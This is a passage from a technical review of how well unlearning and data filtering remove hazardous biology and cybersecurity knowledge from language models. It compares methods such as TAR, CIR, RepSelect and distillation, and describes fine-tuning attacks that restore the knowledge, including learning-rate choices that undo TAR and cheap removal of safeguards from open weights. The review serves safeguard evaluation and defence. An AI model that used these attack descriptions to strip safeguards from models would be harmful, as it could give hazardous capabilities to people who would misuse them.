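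The same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on whether its resistance is measured in fine-tuning steps or dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text on potentially dangerous biology out of language models' training data, and reports that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes such filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective as defences added after training, which an attacker can undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost about $50. If so, anyone with the right text and skills could reverse the most tamper-resistant type of safeguard so far for very little money.

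Neither price includes the cost of finding the data. Most viral protein sequences are public, so leaving out this cost makes sense for protein models, but it could be the largest cost for other kinds of hazardous text. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a particular virus family to do well on that family and did not readily generalise from others. They suggest controlling access to the data or the models.

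Attackers also need expertise, but they may now need less of it. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research organisation GovAI describes language models as a way to remove safeguards from open biological models. It says that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them outright.

A claim such as "the model has forgotten virology" would therefore be more useful if it included how many examples, how many training steps and how much computing the best known attack needed, how skilled the attackers were, and which hazardous texts they had to obtain.

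### Reading a cost curve

A graph of model score against attacker effort needs at least three lines, one each for the original model, the unlearned model and a model never exposed to the hazardous knowledge. The numbers below are invented.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65% | 66% | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Unlearned model | 25% | 28% | 50% | 64% | 68% |
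| Never-exposed model | 25% | 25% | 29% | 50% | 67% |

Comparing how many training steps each model needs to reach a given score is more informative than comparing scores after a fixed number of steps. A tester who stopped after 10 steps would think that unlearning had removed almost everything. At 10,000 steps, the tester would see full recovery, but the never-exposed model had also nearly caught up by then. The unlearned model reaches 50% after 100 steps and the never-exposed model after 1,000, so the attacker needs a tenth as many steps with the unlearned model.

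For a model $m$ and a target score $s$, the cost is

$$C_m(s) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{effort}(a, m, s)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is again the set of feasible attacks, and the effort is whatever attack $a$ needs to bring the model to that score. The ratio $C_{unlearned}(s)/C_{never}(s)$ is 0.1 in the example. A ratio near 1 would mean that the unlearned model was about as costly to teach as one with nothing to recover.

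Deeb and Roger object that relearning time alone doesn't show whether knowledge was hidden or removed, because nobody knows how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need to learn it. The never-exposed line answers this objection. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes the line in its relearning test and treats it as the target.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, made a comparison of this kind using chess. They trained some models on games but left the replies to check out of the training loss, so the models read those moves without being trained to predict them. Other models learned the replies and then lost the skill, either because training on it stopped or through unlearning by gradient ascent or representation misdirection. The models never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to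 acquire it as the models that had once had it, even though both started out giving legal replies the same probability.

When Marosi and Antal resumed training on data without the replies to check, the models unlearned by gradient ascent regained most of the skill within 12 steps, while models that had never been trained on it barely changed. Because the further training didn't teach the skill directly, much of it must have survived in the weights. The unlearned models had a smaller advantage on a grammar skill in models trained on web text, where those never trained on the skill needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens to learn it as the unlearned ones.

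The starting score was also a poor predictor of how much training a model needed to learn a skill it had never been trained on. Where these models scored close to the minimum, it correctly predicted which of two training runs would need more training only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A measure of how well a normally trained model does at the same stage of general training was right for 85% of the pairs.

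### Why a slow start can mislead

Every point on a measured curve depends on how well the tester chose the attack. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, and measured its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. With a learning rate of 0.000001, accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. With a rate ten times higher, it reached 63.8% after about 66 steps. The first attack failed because its steps were too small, so its result isn't evidence that the knowledge can't be recovered.

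Poor settings can also distort comparisons between methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes each unlearned model on 50 documents, at one learning rate and for at most 500 steps. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and claims only to rank them. But the ranking may also depend on the settings. At the lower learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' test, a model unlearned with gradient difference reached 44.4% after 510 steps, well above the TAR model. At the higher rate, it took about 70 steps to reach 61.6%, so TAR's apparent advantage disappeared.

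Different summaries of the same recovery curve can also give different impressions of how hard unlearning is to reverse. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), 90% recovery took 820 steps with the paper's own method and 290 with a version of NPO, which suggests the paper's method was almost three times as hard to reverse. But the area under its recovery curve was only a quarter smaller, at 31.5 compared with 42.0. Both models were fine-tuned with the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

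A tester who has tried only some attacks knows only that an attacker needs no more effort than the easiest successful attack took. This also applies to the never-exposed model. If the tester attacks it with badly chosen settings, teaching it the hazardous knowledge will look harder than it is, and the unlearned model will seem to have kept more of that knowledge than it did. The tester should therefore search for the best settings separately for each model. *TamperBench* (2026) does this for each combination of 21 open models and nine attacks.

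Even a well-chosen attack can be slow to recover knowledge that was strongly suppressed rather than removed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned networks to stop using some rules of an artificial grammar, then trained them on the full grammar again. For the lowest level of the grammar, retraining took longer than training a network from random weights, because it first had to undo the suppression.

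The evidence also conflicts on whether larger models will be harder to restore, but the studies measured different things. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered protein models needed more computing to match unfiltered ones of the same size, a target that gets harder as models grow. Marosi and Antal found that as chess models improved, restoring a fixed level of skill took a smaller share of the tokens a new model would need. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of help may therefore find better models easier to restore, even if full recovery takes more computing.

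### What greater access does to the comparison

The warning from the demographic results is stronger when the attacker has the model's weights. That attacker can use every prompt and probe other attackers can, and can also fine-tune the model, so their best attack is at least as strong. The 2018 probe detected leakage without any fine-tuning of the model. A developer who has tested only a model's answers therefore has even less reason to assume that the best attacker would also fail.

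When attackers train the model on their own data, a successful attack is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. After 10,000 steps on virology papers, a language model may have learned virology from those papers.

How much this weakens the warning depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims to have removed the knowledge, recovery counts against that only when it takes less effort than teaching the knowledge to a model that never had it. If the claim is that a released model is safe, it doesn't matter whether the attacker recovered the knowledge or taught it again, because the resulting model is equally useful to the attacker. Recovery from a handful of examples counts against both claims.

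### Does unlearning help if the provider keeps the weights?

AISI notes that providers that keep their weights private can also filter content and control who uses the model. These defences can fail, and unlearning could then limit the damage. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, although jailbreaking had become harder. Even suppressing knowledge without removing it could help, since prompts recovered very little from some models, such as RR, whose knowledge fine-tuning restored. Unlearning also stays with the weights if someone steals them and runs them without the provider's filters.

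A provider with good filters has less need for unlearning, which also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users. The provider can turn a filter off for a vetted virologist, but to restore unlearned knowledge it has to keep and serve a second model. Users can also paste the missing material into a prompt, so the provider needs filters anyway. Unlearning is therefore worth considering as an extra safeguard if it does little damage to the model's knowledge of nearby subjects. It can be useful without removing the knowledge from the weights, provided the provider doesn't describe suppression as removal.

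A provider can also respond when a defence fails, by blocking the new attack, closing the accounts involved or withdrawing the model. Releasing the weights gives up most of this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. AISI agrees, but adds that a developer can still slow the model's spread by stopping downloads and can offer a safer replacement. Existing copies will keep working, though, and the developer can't strengthen their defences as computing gets cheaper and attacks improve. An estimate of an attack's cost made at release may therefore be too high a few years later. AISI recommends that auditors with full access fine-tune an open model to bring out its worst capabilities before its release.

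## Which removal methods have withstood later attacks?

Fine-tuning usually brings unlearned knowledge back, so several groups have tried to make removal last. Some simulate this attack during training. Others edit only what is specific to the hazardous facts, train a new network to copy the unlearned model's behaviour, or leave hazardous text out of the training data from the start.

### Rehearsing the attack

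Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, dates from 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on hazardous material as an attacker might, and measures how much of the ability comes back. The developer then changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, training minimises

$$L_{retain}(\theta) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{train}}\left[K(a(\theta))\right]$$

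where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, $K$ for the hazardous knowledge that those weights show, and $\gamma$ for the importance of resisting attacks. $\mathcal{A}_{train}$ contains only the attacks that the developer rehearses. The rehearsals have to be short, because the developer runs them throughout training, whereas a real attacker runs one attack and can let it go on for as long as it helps.

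RepNoise, from the same year, works without rehearsal by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text towards random noise, so that fine-tuning has less information to recover.

Neither TAR nor RepNoise held up well when others varied the attack. The clearest case is Rosati and colleagues' test of TAR, in which a tenfold higher learning rate undid the protection within about 66 steps. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparisons, calling it expensive and delicate, and cited two earlier retests in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested RepNoise on small models meant to lose either Korean or multiplication and division. It tried several learning rates for the attack and kept the most successful result. RepNoise's protection weakened significantly as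 the attack grew from 40 steps to 500.

SAM, the variant of NPO that resisted relearning less well than PARS, rehearses relearning with less computation. Before each unlearning update, it moves the weights one step towards relearning the forget set and computes the update from there. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) compared SAM with ordinary NPO on biology facts in Llama-3.1-8B. After a fine-tuning attack, the model gave the correct answers an average probability per token of 15.6% with SAM and 14.8% with NPO. A model that had not undergone unlearning gave them 16.8%. Xiao and colleagues also found that SAM's benefits were small and inconsistent.

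A developer can instead simulate attacks on the model's activations during training. *Deep Ignorance* tried this with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. Training searched for changes to the activations at six layers that would make the model produce the unwanted text, then taught the model to resist them. This helped against some prompt-based attacks, but otherwise the model did about as well without it.

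Similarly, none of the strengthened adversaries of 2018 stopped the leakage completely. TAR's developers had the harder task because an attacker with a copy of the weights can choose new data, a new learning rate and a much longer run, while the fresh probe of 2018 used the same architecture and training data as the adversary.

### Editing only what is specific to the facts

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that earlier methods are weak because of what those methods edit. When they made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the update also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Damaging the model's representation of "capital" is one of many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is".

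The arithmetic of a weight update shows how this happens. For one matrix of weights $W$, the update is a sum over tokens,

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t \, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the activation vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient that training sends back to its output. For some other input with activations $a'$, the output then changes by $\sum_t g_t (a_t \cdot a')$. The more $a'$ overlaps with $a_t$, the more the edit affects it.

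Suppose the activations are (10, 1, 0) for the question about France and (10, 0, 1) for the one about Spain, where the first number represents everything that questions about capitals have in common. The dot product of the France activation with itself is 101, and with the Spain activation it is 100, so an edit aimed at France affects Spain almost as much. Removing the shared part from $a_t$ before computing the update leaves (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the France activation is 1 and with the Spain activation 0, so each update is far weaker but affects only France.

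This also suggests why a selective edit might survive an attack. If unlearning has damaged the shared first coordinate, an attacker who trains the model on Spain also repairs it for France. But training on Spain does not affect damage to the second coordinate, because the Spanish activations there are zero.

CIR applies this idea to the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that probably store most factual knowledge:

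1. Run the model on the forget set, and record the activations entering each block and the gradients coming back to it.
2. Find the directions that many of these vectors share, namely their average and the principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. Remove the average and the leading components from every vector, 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
4. Compute the weight update from what is left.

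The gradients come from a loss that makes each block's output on hazardous text stop resembling its original output. This loss, called MLP Breaking, kept little biology knowledge out of Llama-3.1-8B when used alone in Xiao and colleagues' retraining test.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on the same model and stopped unlearning once the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it for 100 passes over 80% of the facts, and tested it on the other 20%. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best baseline in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. It took less than three seconds of computing per fact.

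Those multiples are so large partly because none of the baselines lowered accuracy by more than one point under the same 0.1% limit, so the researchers let them do 30 times as much damage. The test also used only a fifth of the 112 biology questions, or about 22, so a single question could move the score by more than four points.

Sondej and Yang argue that damage to general performance predicts whether unlearning will last. Across 50 runs, attacks undid only the unlearning that took place after this damage reached 0.1%. This would help explain Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since they allowed a loss of up to 5% on retained knowledge. But Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, taking the highest value at which the pattern held in those same runs, so it needs testing on new ones.

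### What outsiders found when they tested CIR

While developing their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), Xiao and colleagues evaluated CIR on Llama-3.1-8B using the test with separate facts T and V. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on the biology questions, 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Method | Biology after retraining on T | Cybersecurity after retraining on T | MMLU, biology and cybersecurity versions |
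|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% | 55.8% | 58.7%, 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 64.8%, 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 64.5%, 64.7% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 54.6% | 45.5%, 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 47.6% | 50.5% | 63.7%, 64.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 39.5% | 43.3% | 63.5%, 64.7% |

With MLP Breaking, CIR reduced the share of above-chance accuracy remaining after the attack to 12% in biology and 37% in cybersecurity, with almost no drop in MMLU. These results are far better than those of other methods in tests of this kind, and they come from people who did not invent CIR, though 37% is still substantial. With RMU, CIR prevented most of the general damage but little of the recovery, so its success depends on the loss function that supplies the gradients.

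Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the cybersecurity recovery is due to guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which the attack raised accuracy and 14% of the rest. Those percentages represent about 11 of 21 questions and one of seven, so chance could explain the difference.

The other outside test gives CIR a better result but is weaker evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, applied CIR to three models from the Llama and Qwen families, then fine-tuned each on a fifth of the forget set. No score rose by more than one point. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, biology went from 32.4% to 33.4%. But in the same test, a model unlearned with ELM recovered only to 41.2%, whereas Che and colleagues' tampering attacks had restored ELM on the same base model to 71%, about its score before unlearning.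 The fine-tuning was evidently too light to recover much of the knowledge that other methods leave behind, so CIR's result adds little to Xiao and colleagues' test.

Li, Li and colleagues were testing a method of their own, FDCU, which is selective in a different way. They suspect that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce an answer alone and recruits other weights to block it. FDCU therefore estimates whether each weight $\theta_i$ currently helps to produce the hazardous answer $y$ to a question $x$:

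$$A_i = \theta_i \, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

If $A_i$ is zero or negative, the weight isn't helping to produce the answer, and FDCU shrinks its update to about a twentieth of the normal size. It also shrinks updates to weights that matter for ordinary text, so unlearning has to work mainly by weakening the weights that produce the answer. FDCU's biology score on Llama after the attack was 32.5%, less than a point below CIR's, and the same doubt about the attack's strength applies.

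### Moving the edit into the minor directions

MCU removes the shared directions from the activations before computing the loss, so a change along those directions never lowers the loss, whereas CIR computes the loss as usual and then removes the directions from the vectors that make up the update. Xiao and colleagues remove the average and the leading principal components, 8 directions in total for biology and 32 for cybersecurity.

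Their theory is that retraining reverses changes quickly along dominant directions and slowly along minor ones. It predicts that this should help by itself, but on WMDP it helped only a little. Adding MCU to RMU lowered the biology score after retraining by 1.1 points and the cybersecurity score by 0.7. The effect was larger on Deeb and Roger's Years dataset, where the score after retraining fell from 64.3% to 54.9%, but MMLU also fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. On WMDP, MCU helped most when combined with CIR. Without CIR, the models' loss on Wikipedia text rose by 10% or more, and damage that large may give the attacker plenty to repair whichever directions the loss favours.

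A control experiment gives the theory better support. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, the researchers removed the same number of directions but picked them at random or from the middle of the ranking. After retraining, the cybersecurity score was 37.6% with random directions and 36.9% with middle-ranked ones, about the same as with CIR alone. It was 31.6% when they removed the leading directions. So the choice of directions matters, at least in this setting. The number can matter too. When they removed only two, the biology score recovered to 36.7%, a worse result than without MCU.

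Before the attack, the cybersecurity model with MCU scored 25.9% and the one without it scored 20.2%. A developer who looked only at these scores would have chosen the model without MCU, which later leaked more.

### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi developed CIR's idea into RepSelect, a method that takes less compute. The developer first trains a small set of added weights on the forget set, so that the model shows the hazardous knowledge more clearly, and discards them after unlearning. With these weights in place, the developer computes the update for the whole forget set in one pass. A singular value decomposition then splits each block's update into directions, ranked by their singular values $\lambda_i$, which measure how much of the update lies along each direction.

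RepSelect weakens the leading directions instead of deleting them. Among the top 512, it multiplies the part of the update along direction $i$ by

$$\frac{\lambda_{min}}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest singular value of the 512. A direction with 100 times that value keeps 1% of its strength, and the last of the 512 keeps all of it. The method applies the result as a single change to the weights.

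To see what this leaves untouched, Sondej and colleagues looked at which words in biology text the directions favoured. The leading directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common words such as "the", while the minor ones responded to narrow technical details. When they simulated a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the leading 50 directions accounted for 34% of the attacker's change within the directions they analysed. The share was between 33% and 41% for the changes made by four older unlearning methods, and about 6% for those made by RepSelect.

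They also prove a limit on how much an attack can interfere with the edit. Suppose that RepSelect changes nothing along the leading $k$ directions and that the attacker's update is proportional to the forget-set gradient. The share of the attack that overlaps with the edited directions is then

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the leading directions account for 95% of the total, only 5% of the attack can affect the unlearning. This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which describes something like one training step on data that resemble the forget set. A long attack on different data might not satisfy that assumption.

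The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using five datasets for each. Three covered knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and real individuals, and two covered tendencies to endorse animal abuse and to flatter the user. They limited every method to the same small amount of disruption on Wikipedia text, then attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on related material that excluded the test items. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of the correct or harmful answer after the attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines, with a median of 10 times.

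The biology results for Llama show what lies behind such a ratio. The table gives the average probability per token of the correct answer.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
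| Rounding the weights to four bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning only along minor directions | – | – | 2.7% |

After the strongest attack, RepSelect's score was 13 points below the original model's, and NPO's was 2 points below. NPO had removed little to begin with because it reached the disruption limit early. RepSelect's advantage doesn't depend on that strict limit. When the researchers allowed up to 30 times as much disruption, every baseline still ended above 11%. RepSelect reached 0.5% at the loosest setting, but its MMLU score there was only 49%, so that setting is of little practical use. At the standard setting, RepSelect lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

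An attacker who knows how RepSelect works might try to fine-tune in the directions it edits. Sondej and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind, including the one in the last row, and both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

These are strong results for a method that takes 5 to 20 minutes to run, but the developers chose its settings partly by the score they report. For each method, an automatic search tried 30 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest answer probability after the fine-tuning attack. The baselines were tuned the same way, so the comparison is fair. But the 3.8% may make removal look more complete than it is, because it was used to choose the settings, which is the reasoning behind the first prediction. The other rows of the table are more reassuring because those attacks played no part in the search. The main attack ran for ten passes, and the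 researchers report its strongest result at any point. For the attack along minor directions, they also report the worst-case result across three step sizes. Given how a change of learning rate affected TAR, an obvious test for outsiders would be to try a wide range of learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison also lacked a model that had never been exposed to these facts. Such a model would still give the correct words some probability, so 3.8% might mean that a little knowledge survived or that none did. The lack of this baseline also makes another result hard to interpret. With five worked examples in the prompt, a version of the Llama model tuned for that test scored 0.1% on biology, compared with 51.7% for a model with no unlearning. Someone who had never studied biology would score higher than 0.1% by guessing, so the score probably reflects some disruption of the model's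 answers as well as missing knowledge.

RepSelect is much less effective on tendencies. On animal abuse, it lowered the probability of the harmful answer by only 13% after the attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that the reduction applies to every token, so over 50 tokens the probability falls to $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.1% of its original value. But this calculation covers only one exact wording. A harmful reply can be worded in countless ways, and making one wording a thousand times less likely doesn't make harmful replies as a whole a thousand times rarer. Sondej and Yang had expected the difficulty, because the representations behind a tendency are common across many texts, and a method that spares common representations will spare the tendency too.

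For hazardous knowledge, the main limit is scale. The biology forget set consisted of paraphrases of 189 facts. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require better data than now exists and unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. Removing a short list of critical facts therefore looks much more feasible than removing a whole field. They also found that plain unlearning carries over poorly between languages. Unlearning the fact about Paris in English weakened it 54% as much in German, but only 16% as much in Russian and 4% in Portuguese, so a developer would probably have to repeat the process in several languages.

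### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee and colleagues doubt that training a model to produce different outputs can ever remove knowledge robustly, and they ran an experiment to show why. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained a second model, which they call the oracle, on only the English half, so it had no exposure to Korean. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

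This is perfect unlearning by the usual definition, since the model now behaves like the oracle, which has never seen Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the unlearned model learned it much faster than the oracle. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the model was supposed to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. The knowledge had stayed in the model's weights without affecting its outputs, so even a careful comparison of those outputs with the oracle's can miss it.

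Another network, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. It had the same outputs as the other imitator, but it had never contained any Korean, and the oracle's answers could not have taught it any.

*Distillation* trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an unwanted ability in a model with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which makes the output as uncertain as possible on the forget set. They then distilled that model into a new network. Restoring the ability by retraining was much harder in the new network than in the model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as hard as in a network trained from scratch on filtered data.

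In distillation, the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that no longer affects them. For the same reason, it will probably inherit whatever the first step fails to suppress. In the arithmetic task, the RMU model still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and its distilled copy was less robust. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that many unlearned models reveal answers when asked 128 times. Distillation passes on full probabilities, including small ones, so such leakage might well carry over.

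A new network has to learn everything else again too, which costs about as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

$$\theta_{student} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha = 0$, the student is just the unlearned model. As $\alpha$ rises towards 1, less of the old network remains, the repair takes longer, and the unwanted ability becomes harder to restore. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with computing cost. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

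Lee and colleagues' evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. For WMDP they used Gemma-2-2B, shrank its weights by a quarter without adding noise, and repaired it with an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant in both biology and cybersecurity, across seven kinds of relearning attack. But it also lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible, but testing that explanation would require a much longer one.

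Sondej and colleagues present RepSelect as evidence that editing a finished model can remove knowledge robustly. This conflicts less with Lee and colleagues' results than it appears to. Lee and colleagues' first imitator could change its weights in any way to match the oracle, and gradient descent found a shallow change. Their experiment doesn't rule out that an edit that controls where the change is made could remove knowledge robustly. RepSelect has been shown to work on a few hundred facts, whereas Korean made up half of the training data in the distillation experiment. Nobody has yet compared a model edited with RepSelect to one that was never exposed to the knowledge, which is the standard that distillation met in the language task.

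For now, distillation makes the most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to reduce running costs, because unlearning before distilling would add little expense.

### Leaving the hazardous text out

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden remains for any text that the filter catches. *Deep Ignorance* did this for biology with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A language model first extracted key terms from the WMDP forget text, and any training document with two or more of them was sent for review. More than 90% of documents had fewer and were kept without review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which of the others to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

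The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. The team reports no loss in unrelated abilities. Knowledge of neighbouring biology is a harder test, because a filter designed to err towards removing too much will also remove some harmless science.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other methods compared. According to the paper, earlier safeguards withstood at most several hundred steps, and often far fewer. No defence applied to an already trained language model has been shown to resist an attack of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack is now cheap.

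The WMDP biology test probably overstates how well the filter works, because the filter's key terms came from the WMDP forget text, which was drawn from the papers behind the test questions. The filter may have missed hazardous text on subjects that WMDP doesn't cover. The released models are still valuable for testing unlearning. One was trained on all the data and others on filtered versions of it, so the filtered models can serve as comparison models that saw little or none of the hazardous material, which most WMDP experiments have lacked.

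*Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences it tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Fairness researchers could not have used this approach, because the demographic cues are in the message the classifier has to read. Keeping race out of the training labels would not have helped much, since Elazar and Goldberg could recover race from their first encoder, which they had trained only on sentiment.
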